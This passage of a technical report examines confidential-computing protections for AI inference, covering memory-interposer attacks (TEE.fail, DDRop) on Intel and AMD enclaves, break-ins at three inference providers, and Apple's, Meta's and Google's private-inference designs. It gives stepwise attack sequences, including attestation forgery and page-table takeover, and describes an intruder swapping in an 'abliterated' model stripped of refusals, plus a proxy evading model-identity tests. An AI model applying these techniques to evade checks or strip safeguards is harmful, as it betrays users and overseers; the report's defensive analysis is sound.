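where d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone can see h, r and s. An observer who also learns k can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

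d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n).

The signing program must therefore never reveal k, which is typically 256 bits long and impossible to guess. But programs often process k a few bits at a time. If a program processes four bits at a time, each piece has only 16 possible values, and a dictionary of the kind described above can identify the pieces one by one. Intel (2025) describes the earlier WireTap attack as using a dictionary built from data with few possible values, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5.

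An attacker with the private key can sign a statement that any machine is running any code. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers could also extract other cryptographic keys from TDX and SEV-SNP.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains how the same theft undermines confidential GPUs. An NVIDIA attestation report shows that a GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but nothing in it ties that GPU to a particular virtual machine. A dishonest provider could exploit this as follows:

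1. It buys an Intel server, attaches an interposer and extracts the attestation key.
2. It sets up a second machine with no protection at all.
3. When the hospital's client asks for attestation, the provider signs a false statement that contains the approved launch measurement and a public key of its own.
4. It requests a genuine report from a confidential GPU that it also runs, and forwards that report as if it described the second machine.
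5. The client accepts both and encrypts the prompt with the provider's key.

The hospital's checks would all succeed, and the provider could read every prompt. The provider needs to tamper with only one server, and a different one can handle the prompts, even one without an Intel processor. Intel could stop verifiers from accepting the stolen key if it learned of the theft, but a customer who receives a forged attestation has no reason to report anything.

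NVIDIA could make this harder by including the virtual machine's identity in the GPU's report. The attacker would then have to make the GPU report a false identity for the virtual machine, as well as obtain the GPU's signature. Even so, the prompt and the session keys pass through the CVM's memory, so an attacker who breaks the CVM doesn't need to attack the GPU.

### DDRop and the replay of old data

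TEE.fail only observes memory traffic. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to tamper with DDR5 memory, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Battering RAM's address manipulation is impractical on DDR5 because DDR5 uses a new command format.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, which exploits the memory's error handling. An interposer introduces an error into a write command, so the memory module discards it. The interposer also blocks the module's error alert, so the processor treats the write as successful. The next time the processor reads that address, it gets the old data, which decrypts correctly because it was valid when the processor wrote it.

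The attack on TDX uses this to take over a page table. The attacker runs a CVM of its own on the same server:

1. It leaves carefully chosen data in a page of memory, encrypted under its own CVM's key.
2. The hypervisor asks Intel's trusted firmware to turn that page into a page table for the attacker's CVM.
3. The firmware writes empty entries to clear the page, and the interposer discards those writes.
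4. The processor reads the leftover data as page-table entries, which let the attacker's CVM reach any physical address in the server.

From there, the attacker can corrupt the settings of a victim's CVM, including a flag that allows debugging. The settings are encrypted under a different key, so the attacker can only turn them into random noise. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory in readable form and restores the original settings. The victim keeps running, and its attestation doesn't change.

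The attacker can also start its own CVM with a backdoor, then replace the recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted program. The hardware signs the false measurement, and a remote customer sends prompts to the backdoored CVM. Unlike the forgery with a stolen key, this attack works only on a server that contains the interposer.

TDX has an optional cryptographic integrity mode, in which the processor can detect writes made with the wrong key. Intel recommended this mode as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It would stop DDRop's attack on the victim's CVM, but not the forged measurement that would fool a hospital checking attestation, because there the attacker uses the correct key for their own CVM.

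To use DDRop, an attacker must visit the server to install the board, which takes minutes, and must control the server's operating system or hypervisor and its BIOS. After the visit, the attack runs entirely in software. On DDR5 machines, it affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The published attestation forgery applies to TDX. De Meulemeester and colleagues paid $159 per set for parts when they built ten, not counting development and assembly. They have released the designs, so another team would have much less development to do.

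DDRop shows that an attacker who can attach a board to the memory can tamper by replay without the TEE hardware detecting it. Asad and Grunseid's statement that the hardware detects such tampering may still hold against a malicious hypervisor without physical access.

### Why Intel and AMD don't plan fixes

Intel classes interposer attacks as out of scope. It cites a 2021 paper on the limits of its memory encryption, which offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. In the same statement, Intel credited the security company Fortanix with reporting a potential replay attack using an interposer, almost a year before DDRop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected but does not change this position.

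AMD also excludes physical attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason for announcing no mitigations for TEE.fail. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD's response to a separate report about attackers with access to the motherboard, gives the same reason.

Excluding physical attacks from a threat model doesn't always prevent a fix. In December 2025, AMD released updates for several generations of its EPYC chips after researchers found a physical attack that could run code on the chips' security processor, even though the attack was out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as additional protection. AMD likely fixed this flaw because it could do so with new firmware, whereas adding freshness to memory encryption would probably require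 a new processor design.

NVIDIA's design clearly takes some physical attacks into account, since it encrypts NVLink and PCIe to protect against someone who taps the wires between chips. But its GPUs rely on Intel or AMD for the confidential virtual machine (CVM), so the threat model for the whole server also excludes the physical attacks that Intel or AMD excludes.

These exclusions are public, and every threat model has to exclude something, but customers often believe they are being promised broader protection. *TEE.fail* introduces TEEs as a response to people uploading their data to servers they do not control. Intel advises customers to find out how the machines they trust are physically protected, which means asking the provider.

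### When the provider has the machine in hand

Customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider. But the provider owns the servers, and its staff are best placed to open them. A threat model that excludes attackers with physical access therefore seems to exclude the provider, the party it was meant to guard against.

A cloud provider's employees have different kinds of access. At a large provider, an administrator may be able to log in to thousands of hosts without ever entering the building, while a technician who replaces memory modules may have no password for any of them. Cameras, locked racks and records of who opened which cabinet make it riskier to visit a server secretly. DDRop requires control of both the software and the hardware, so no single employee could carry it out if the provider strictly separates the two kinds of access.

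| Attacker | Controls the host's software | Can touch the server | Does a TEE help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder from the internet | Yes | No | Yes, unless they have a software attack like Mior |
| Remote administrator | Yes | No | Yes, with the same exception |
| Technician without a login | No | Yes | Mostly, unless someone else controls the host |
| Owner of a small hosting company | Yes | Yes | Little against a skilled owner |
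| Large provider acting as a company | Yes | Yes | Little |

The first two rows cover much real risk. Nothing published about the leaks that Dragos traced in November 2026 suggests that anyone attached hardware to a server. The intruders who copied incoming prompts at inference providers would have collected only ciphertext if customers had encrypted the prompts for an attested TEE.

A customer still needs a way to check that the server is in a guarded building, because ordinary attestation identifies the processor and the code but not the location. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines are theirs by identifying the certificates those machines use in attestation. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a related assurance that a CVM is running in a data centre. If a hospital accepted only machines on a large provider's list, a criminal could no longer use a key stolen from a server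 in a garage. They would have to steal a key from a listed machine or install an interposer in one.

Such a list doesn't help against people who are allowed inside. A rogue technician could install the interposer in a few minutes and leave it in place. An accomplice with administrator rights could begin the attack months later, after the cameras have overwritten the recording of the visit. De Meulemeester and colleagues also warn that someone could plant interposers or modified memory modules during shipping. The attacker would then only need to control the software once the server was running, without ever entering the building. A provider can reduce this risk by inspecting modules on delivery and after maintenance, but a remote customer can't check that it does.

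Small hosts are a harder case because the owner of a company with two racks may install the memory, set the BIOS options and hold the administrator password. Duties can't be split when there is only one person, and an outside data centre that guards the racks will still let their owner in. Against such an owner, attestation stops casual snooping and raises the skill needed for anything more, roughly as Umbra's code-attested level does on a stranger's Mac. That might be enough for a customer with mildly private prompts, but it is poor protection for patient records sent to the cheapest confidential GPU on a marketplace, and even less adequate for secret weights worth millions sent to a host that could profit from copying them.

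A state can get more by compelling the provider to cooperate than by seizing a server. Police who unplug a server and carry it away get little, because the processor loses its memory keys when the power goes off and the weights on disk should be encrypted. With the provider's help, they could install an interposer, leave the server running, and read new prompts as they arrived. With a forged attestation, they could also obtain the key to the weights from the model owner's key server, which would release it automatically. Splitting duties between the technician and the administrator offers no protection, because a legal order to the company can bind both. A customer who fears such an order has to consider which country the server is in, even if the attestation passes verification.

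## The November 2026 break-ins at NEAR AI, Phala and Prime Intellect

In November 2026, details emerged of break-ins at three inference providers. None of the published accounts involves physical access to a server. NEAR AI and Phala sell inference inside TEEs, while Prime Intellect sold ordinary inference with a ZDR policy.

In all three cases, the provider or a company it rents from controls the hardware, and the intruders appear to have been outsiders. Customers of NEAR AI and Phala had to trust the chip makers and the published software inside the TEE. Their threat model covered dishonest administrators and a compromised host, but left out flaws in that software. Prime Intellect's customers had to trust everything the company ran. The break-ins at NEAR AI and Phala threatened the secrecy of prompts, and the one at Prime Intellect damaged the integrity of answers.

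### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the TEE

In a typical private-inference service, a proxy decrypts each request inside the TEE and passes it to the serving software. NEAR AI uses SGLang, which also accepts administrator commands, including one that updates a running model's weights. Operators are supposed to protect these commands with a password. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that NEAR AI never set one, so only its proxy kept outsiders from using the commands. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker sent a request that exploited a flaw in the proxy to reach SGLang and used it to run malicious code.

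| Part of the TCB | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, GPU and firmware | Keep the host out of the TEE's memory | No reported failure |
| Configuration of the TEE | Require a password for administrators' commands | Failed |
| NEAR AI's proxy | Keep outside requests away from those commands | Failed |
| SGLang | Never run incoming data as code | Failed |

The hardware appears to have worked as designed, but attestation wouldn't have warned customers. The missing password was part of the published configuration, so a client that checked the server would have found the software it expected. The intruder's code ran later, and a launch measurement covers only what the machine loads at launch.

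NEAR AI accepts in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder then moved from that server to other systems. They downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that ran outside the TEE. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys. The company found no sign that the intruder had reached stored conversations or uploaded files from the chat product.

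A TEE is designed to protect the program inside it from the host, and it does much less to contain that program if it is compromised. Tyche, the nested design described in the first section, would prevent an intruder in the serving software from directly reaching the provider's other systems.

NEAR AI says requests could have been exposed only on 8 November, but Miller says the attack began on 6 November. Both could be right if the attacker took two days to gain access to requests. Still, customers who sent passwords or keys through the service on 6 or 7 November would be wise to replace those too.

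Some of the people affected may not know it. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026), by 10 November NEAR AI had not said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. They could include users of Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which runs GLM 5.3 Flash chats in a TEE operated by NEAR AI, but the company had not said whether the affected server handled any of those chats. It had also not said which versions of SGLang were vulnerable, which made it harder for other operators to tell whether they had the same problem.

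An intruder inside a TEE might also copy its private keys and impersonate it later. dstack, the open-source software that NEAR AI and Phala both build on, ties a TEE's certificate to its launch measurement and doesn't produce a fresh attestation for each session. Phala's *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* defends this design by arguing that an attacker would first have to extract the key from inside a production CVM. If that happened, the remedy would be to revoke the measurement so that clients stop accepting it. The NEAR AI attack makes such a theft more plausible. NEAR AI replaced its credentials afterwards and has not reported that a TEE key was stolen.

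### Phala: a TEE in bypass mode

Phala runs models only in TEEs. For example, its *DeepSeek V4 Flash* page lists a model with 284 billion weights that runs in a GPU TEE, with attestation and receipts, for 40 cents per million output tokens.

Miller, who links to Phala's incident report, writes that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. That alone shouldn't have exposed any prompts, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode meant for testing, so it lacked the protection customers were paying for.

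| Part of the system | TCB as sold | TCB on the breached server |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, GPU and firmware | Included | Included |
| Software that handles prompts | Included | Included; failed because it ran in bypass mode |
| Host and its administrators | Excluded | Included |
| Monitoring dashboard | Excluded | Included; failed by letting the attacker in |

The last column is an inference from Miller's account. If the TEE is not protecting the prompts, anyone who can reach the host may be able to read them, and every system with a route to the host becomes part of the TCB.

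Miller argues that a TEE would have stopped this attack if Phala had used it properly. A client that insisted on a valid attestation should also have refused to send a prompt to the server. But most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month to 11 November. OpenRouter decrypts requests before it forwards them, so its customers had no encrypted connection of their own to Phala's TEE and depended on OpenRouter to check the attestation.

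Even direct customers could easily skip the check. Phala's *Private Inference* tells developers that their existing code will work once they change one web address, and advises them to save a receipt number when they need proof. The receipt comes back with the answer and can help establish which system produced it, but a dishonest server could already have copied the prompt. Phala's gateway also offers models hosted by other TEE providers, including NEAR AI, so a customer of one company may depend on another's security.

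Citing a post on X, Miller says the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos test were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. OpenRouter's traffic to Phala stopped after 11 November, eight days before Dragos published its findings. TEE providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's daily tokens, so Miller considers them overrepresented among the companies removed. A sample of three companies is poor evidence that TEE providers are less secure than others.

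Phala had suffered a separate break-in at the end of May, through the API that customers use to manage their CVMs. An attacker got into several CVMs and changed a script that runs before the customer's software starts. According to Phala's status page, the first confirmed change was at 22:26 on 31 May. A customer reported something odd at 14:47 the next day, before Phala's monitoring had caught the attack, and engineers fixed the flaw an hour later. Attestation can reveal such a change only if the measurement covers the script and somebody repeats the check after each restart.

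### What volunteer reviewers caught and missed

Private-inference providers publish their code, and public logs preserve attestations and code changes. Outsiders can therefore examine the software a server ran on a given day without asking the company. Most people who do this are volunteers.

Reviewers at teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, came close to preventing the attack on the service. They have reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July. In August, they noted that SGLang's control commands required no password. In September, they added that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching those commands. teemoon acknowledges that its reviewers didn't find the flaw in the proxy or notice that one of the commands could be made to run code.

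NEAR AI had reason enough to set the missing password, even without a known way past the proxy, but it still had not done so in November. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had given Phala a similar warning that some of its production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. Volunteers had described an important weakness at each company before its break-in, but publishing the code and the findings had not ensured that anyone fixed it.

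Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, and of no private-inference provider whose bug bounty covers it. A paid audit of a comparable system suggests what volunteers might be missing. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy guarantees. One involved settings that the server loaded after the launch measurement. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used them to load malicious code while the attestation still looked normal. That kind of flaw is relevant to dstack too. Its developers have fixed the earlier findings they accepted, but a start-up check that the GPU is in confidential mode was still only planned.

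The reviewers' clearest miss was in the encryption offered by Venice, a reseller of private inference whose system builds on the same software. An encrypted exchange on Venice works roughly like this:

1. The customer's app encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it.
2. The app supplies a public key for the TEE to use when it encrypts the answer.
3. Venice's server forwards the prompt and the key.
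4. The TEE decrypts the prompt, generates an answer and encrypts it with the key it received.

A security researcher known as KTibow noticed that the key used to encrypt the answer is sent outside the encrypted prompt, in a part of the request that Venice's server always rewrites. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could so substitute another key and read the answer. In a post on 25 November, KTibow argued that Venice or Phala could also recover the rest of the conversation. Venice's server was therefore part of the trusted computing base (TCB), although end-to-end encryption was supposed to exclude it. If the app put the key inside the encrypted prompt, Venice could not replace it unnoticed.

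Four volunteer reviews since March had missed this flaw. Miller did one of them, and Juraj Bednar, the founder of a hackerspace, did two. Miller blames an unsystematic approach to auditing across the whole field, which is plausible but also shifts blame away from his own review. All four reviews looked at the same code, and four reviews that started from different questions would probably have been more likely to find the problem. A TEE can run the approved code and still send its answer to the wrong person if the approved design lets someone else choose the key.

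### Prime Intellect: a different model behind the same name

At 01:24 UTC on 8 November, an intruder at Prime Intellect replaced a copy of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with an altered one. Customers whose requests reached that copy received answers from the wrong model until 06:35 UTC on 10 November, 53 hours later. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) identifies the replacement as a publicly available "abliterated" version, modified to reduce or remove refusals.

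| Part of the TCB | Result |
|---|---|
| Access controls around the servers | Failed; the company has not explained how |
| Control over which weights the server runs | Failed |
| Chat template, tokenizer and serving configuration | Not modified |
| Handling of prompts and answers | No evidence that the intruder recorded or removed any |

The evidence in the last row is stronger than an assurance alone. Prime Intellect recovered every version of a proxy the intruder used, examined the disks and memory of each machine involved, and has records of the intruder's sessions. It found nothing that read or transferred customers' text. But these are the company's own findings, and its investigation continues.

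Abliterated models can be sold openly and legitimately, and NEAR AI began selling some for cybersecurity work in late October. The harm at Prime Intellect came from serving one to customers who had not chosen it. For example, a homework app that relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests would have lost that safeguard without a change to its own code.

Prime Intellect advised customers in this position to review the answers they had received. Under its ZDR policy, the company keeps no log of requests, so customers can review only what they saved themselves. Not keeping prompts protects their secrecy but also removes evidence that could help repair a failure of integrity.

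The company later tested the altered weights against the originals:

| Test | What it measures | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Refusals of harmful requests | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | Refusals of harmful requests | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | Refusals of harmful requests | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers to graduate-level science questions | Baseline | Unaffected |
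| τ-bench | Tasks that require conversation and the use of tools | Baseline | Unaffected |

The capability scores stayed the same because abliteration is a narrow change. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In many models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in that space. Abliteration typically edits the weights so that the model can no longer move the points along that direction. Ordinary science questions barely involve it, so the altered model answers them almost exactly as before.

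This is why a capability check can't detect the swap, however many questions it contains. Service integrity has to hold for every request, but GPQA Diamond covers only 198, which a model has little reason to refuse. Its score could also miss a less careful swap. For a model that gets 80% of the answers right, the standard error on 198 questions is about 2.8 percentage points, so a small loss of ability would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

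### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A customer can look for a swapped model without the provider's help by comparing its answers with those from a trusted copy. They send the same prompts to both, several times each, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. One suitable measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

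Here a and a′ are two of the provider's answers to a prompt, b and b′ are two from the trusted copy, and k scores how similar two answers are. If the models are the same, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from one source, so the three terms roughly cancel. The customer can estimate how large a result chance alone could produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups and repeating the calculation many times.

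The 2024 audit that found deviating Llama endpoints is evidence that comparing distributions works on commercial services. But the choice of prompts matters more than the choice of statistic. Suppose the altered model handles a share s of requests, and gives a recognisably different answer to a share q of the test prompts. The chance of missing it in n prompts is about

(1 − s·q)ⁿ.

On a capability test, q was close to zero at Prime Intellect, so no practical value of n would have helped. For harmful requests that the original model always refuses, the JailbreakBench figures suggest that q was about 0.99. A customer would then have needed surprisingly few prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer that should have been a refusal:

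| Share of requests handled by the altered model | Test prompts needed |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| Half | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 302 |

The calculation assumes that the provider assigns requests to servers at random. Prime Intellect has not published what share of requests went to the altered deployment. Even if it was only 10%, a customer who sent 29 such prompts every hour would probably have noticed within an hour or two. They could have recorded the genuine model's refusals in advance, so they wouldn't have needed a trusted copy. But they would have needed the provider's permission, so that they didn't appear to be trying to misuse the service.

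That result depends on knowing what to test. A change confined to one topic, such as Eclypsium's change to answers about Taiwan, would have a tiny q. An intruder who controls a proxy in front of the model might also recognise well-known test questions and pass them to the original weights. Customers can make this harder by writing their own questions and mixing them with normal traffic.

A trusted copy can be expensive too. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the earlier version of the model at Prime Intellect, would take up 568 GB at two bytes per weight. A customer could rent enough GPUs for an afternoon to record reference answers, but may not be able to get a copy of a proprietary model. The best reference is then the developer's own API, which the developer can change at any time. Answers can also differ for innocent reasons, such as compressed weights or a new version of the serving software, so a failed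 test is a reason to question the provider but doesn't prove an attack.

There is still little research on the subject. Zhou and colleagues searched specifically for studies on verifying a model's identity, yet only 13.3% of the work in their review concerned service integrity, availability or accountability, while 44.2% examined whether models behave as intended, for example by refusing harmful requests. They also found that none of the seven groups of standards and regulations they compared covered service integrity from the customer's side.

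### Measuring the weights in a TEE

Attestation can identify the weights as well as the code. A provider splits the model file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes those hashes in pairs until one root hash is left. The launch measurement includes the root hash, and the software in the TEE checks each block against it while loading the model. Changing a single weight in the file would change the root hash.

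If Prime Intellect had offered this and its customers' software had checked the root, the swap would have failed quickly. The altered file would not have loaded, or would have produced a different measurement, and clients would have stopped sending prompts. Customers would have had an outage instead of receiving answers from the wrong model. Unlike a statistical test, this check would catch an alteration that affected only one topic.

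The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests several ways in which it could fail:

- Someone could change the weights after loading. SGLang has a command for updating them in a running model, and NEAR AI left that type of command without a password. Eclypsium altered weights in memory from a compromised network card.
- The measurement could leave something out, as Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp. The correct weights give little assurance if the server also loads unmeasured code that can rewrite the answers.
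- An attacker could forge the attestation with a stolen key, as the TEE.fail team did in 2025.

Providers often compress a published model by storing it with fewer bits per weight, which changes the root hash. To trust the new hash, a customer must either repeat the compression or rely on someone who has. As at Phala, a customer who buys through a reseller can check the weights only if the reseller passes on the attestation and leaves the encryption intact. Zhou and colleagues note that, without an additional mechanism of this kind, an intermediary's customers cannot verify which model it serves.

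### Proving the computation

A provider could instead send a mathematical proof that particular weights produced an answer. Such proofs are feasible in principle because it is much cheaper to check a calculation than to repeat it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices. If a provider returns C as the product of A and B, the customer can choose a random vector r and test whether

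A(Br) = Cr.

For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, multiplying A by B in the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. In exact arithmetic modulo a large prime p, an incorrect C passes the test with probability at most 1/p.

The customer still needs the weights and the intermediate results to run this basic test. Cryptographic proof systems replace the weights with a commitment, a short value that binds the provider to specific weights without revealing them. The provider then proves that each step of the calculation used those weights. The customer doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware, administrators or serving software, so a flaw like the one in SGLang would not let an intruder pass off a different model's answer as genuine. A customer who checked every proof would also catch an altered model that handled only one request in a hundred.

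The main obstacle is that generating the proof takes the provider far more computation than generating the answer, particularly for steps other than matrix multiplication. GPUs also round their results, while proofs normally need exact arithmetic, so the provider has to convert the model and the customer has to accept slightly different outputs. The proof must also cover the random choice of each token, or a dishonest provider could keep drawing until it got an answer it liked.

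Published tests give customers little reason to expect such proofs in ordinary services soon. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers had tested defences on production services less than half as often as attacks. A proof of the computation also protects only its integrity, so the provider's staff or an intruder can still read the prompt unless the provider adds encryption or a TEE.

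## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, runs small models on the device and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024. Apple promises that nobody except the user, including its own staff, can read those requests. Apple makes the devices and runs the service, and it owned all of PCC's servers until June 2026, when it began using some of Google's.

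PCC's threat model covers the secrecy of prompts and outputs. It treats Apple's administrators (access level 3) as possible attackers. Unlike Intel's and AMD's threat models for CVMs, it also covers people who physically attack a server (level 4). Users still have to trust the chip makers and the software on their own phone. The design's requirements don't cover availability.

### Five requirements and the attackers they exclude

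Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* starts with stateless computation, in which a server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. This protects old prompts from someone who breaks in later. The inference software deletes a request's data when the request finishes, and the server periodically recycles the memory that handled it. The Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor inside Apple's chips, picks new random encryption keys for the server's data volume at every restart, so if a fault writes a prompt to disk, nobody can read it after the next restart.

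"Enforceable guarantees" means that technical limits, not company policy, must keep the data private. Apple's example of a threat that need not be malicious is a load balancer (a machine that distributes requests among servers) that records user traffic while staff investigate a fault. On PCC, the recording would contain only ciphertext, because the phone encrypts each request for particular servers and the load balancer has no key. Each server can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can add code while the server is running.

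The ban on privileged runtime access guards against administrators and criminals who steal an administrator's password. Cloud servers normally have a remote shell, which lets staff log in and run commands in an emergency. PCC servers have no remote shell, debugger or general-purpose log. The only metrics and log entries that can leave the server are of types that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. The intruder at NEAR AI used an administrator's command inside the TEE to run malicious code, and Apple's rule excludes such commands.

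Apple designed non-targetability on the assumption that some of these protections will eventually fail. It is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over one server, perhaps by tampering with its hardware, from obtaining a particular person's requests. Apple makes tampering harder by taking high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, sealing the server with a tamper switch and inspecting it again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. It also withholds from the routing system any information that could be used to steer a chosen user's request to the compromised server.

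Verifiable transparency addresses the threat from Apple itself, or from anyone who gains control of its software releases and adds a backdoor. Phones send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and nobody can remove a log entry without detection. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, but allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to do so. A malicious release could therefore handle prompts for almost three months before outsiders could examine it, although the log would preserve evidence of the attack.

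### One request, from the phone to deletion

Suppose a patient asks an iPhone to summarise a long hospital letter, and the task needs a larger model than the phone can run.

1. The phone prepares a single-use credential, which shows that the request is valid without identifying the user.
2. It contacts PCC through a relay run by another company. The relay hides the phone's IP address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer, which knows little more than which model the phone needs, proposes a small set of servers that are likely to be free.
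4. The phone checks each server's certificate and confirms that its attested software matches a release in the public log.
5. The phone encrypts the letter so that only the servers that passed can read it.
6. One of those servers decrypts the letter, runs the model and returns the summary.
7. The server deletes the data.

The credential uses a blind signature, which Apple can issue without seeing what it signs. Let m be a number that represents the credential, and let e and n be Apple's public key. The phone picks a random number r and sends Apple m·r^e (mod n), which hides m. Apple signs it with its private key d:

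(m·r^e)^d = m^d · r (mod n).

The phone divides by r and keeps the signature m^d. When the phone later presents m and m^d, Apple can verify the signature but can't connect it to the phone that requested it, because Apple didn't see m when it signed.

The small set of servers limits what one compromised server can reveal. If PCC has N servers and the phone encrypts each request for k of them at random, the compromised server can read a given request with a probability of at most k/N. For someone who sends t requests, the chance that it reads at least one is at most

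1 − (1 − k/N)^t.

With a hypothetical 10,000 servers and k = 10, that limit is 0.1% for one request and 63% for 1,000 requests. A heavy user could eventually have a request exposed, but the attacker couldn't choose the victim, and the request wouldn't include a name unless the prompt did. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could propose the compromised server to everyone, so Apple designed the selection to allow statistical checks for this bias.

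### Google's data centres and a larger TCB

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use by AI agents, while continuing to use its own servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the new models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini.

| | Apple's data centres | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the hardware | Apple | Google |
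| Main chips | Apple silicon | Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip |
| Software in the TCB | Apple's firmware, operating system and inference software | Several companies' firmware, the host's software, the CVM's operating system and the inference software |
| Who approves the PCC software | Apple | Apple |
| Checks on the hardware | Component imaging, a tamper switch and a certificate for each server | A tamper-evident ledger of the hardware and, for sensitive components, attestation from at least two independent vendors |

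The trusted computing base (TCB) has therefore grown. An ordinary confidential virtual machine (CVM) excludes the host's hypervisor from the TCB, but Apple includes the host's software because privileged software outside a CVM can still exploit side channels. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host's software so that outsiders can inspect it.

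Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the expansion "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud". That is fair for the software, since iPhones accept only PCC software that Apple has approved. It is less convincing for the hardware, because Google makes the Titan chip and controls who can enter the building, and users now also depend on Intel's and NVIDIA's chips.

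Requiring attestation from two vendors helps against stolen keys. An attacker who extracted an Intel attestation key, as TEE.fail did, would also need to defeat a second company's chip. Tampering with a genuine server is harder to rule out. Apple published this design three months before the DDRop attack, in which an interposer corrupts the memory of a running TDX server. A second chip might correctly confirm the server's identity without detecting the corruption.

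In its June announcement, Apple said it planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview and to update its security guide later in the year.

### Meta's and Google's equivalents

Meta's Private Processing handles WhatsApp features such as summaries of unread messages. Google's Private AI Compute serves a similar purpose for Google's assistants. Both are designed to keep users' data hidden from the company that runs the service.

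| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple silicon, or Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs | AMD processors at the front end, Google's own TPUs for the models |
| Hiding the user's IP address | Third-party relay | Relay run by Fastly | IP-blinding relay |
| Record of the software | Apple's public log | Log kept by Cloudflare | Published ledger |
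| Outside review | Regular audits of how Apple sets up servers | Trail of Bits, 2025 | NCC Group, 2025 |

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, is unusually open about the system's limits. Traffic between H100 GPUs is unencrypted, and Meta relies partly on the link's speed and the lack of commercial interception equipment to protect it. That protection may not last, since the TEE.fail team has already shown that someone can cheaply build a similar tool for server memory.

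Some WhatsApp features also send requests directly to the chosen server, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. In those cases, Meta relies on random server selection, limits on retries and a minimum number of servers to choose from. To get current information, a model can send up to five web searches per prompt, of up to 100 characters each, through Meta's ordinary servers in readable form. Users can see these searches and turn the feature off. Meta has also switched off the persistent KV cache, which removes the timing leak between customers but means that some work is repeated.

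Outside researchers can inspect Meta's code but not its models or system prompts. The log holds hashes of both, so a researcher could tell that a model had changed without learning how it behaved.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) reports that the attestation didn't tie a server to Meta, a problem that became more important later. It also reports that the client trusted the version that the server's firmware reported, so an attacker with old, vulnerable firmware could claim to have the latest. Meta now checks the version against a certificate signed by AMD. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta addressed all 28 issues before launch.

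In Google's Private AI Compute, a front-end server in an AMD TEE sets up encrypted links to the other servers after attestation succeeds. Google calls this "transitive trust" because trust in the first server extends to the ones behind it. A flaw in the front end could therefore undermine trust in all the servers. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system but reported limited coverage of several components, including the front end, the relay and the log.

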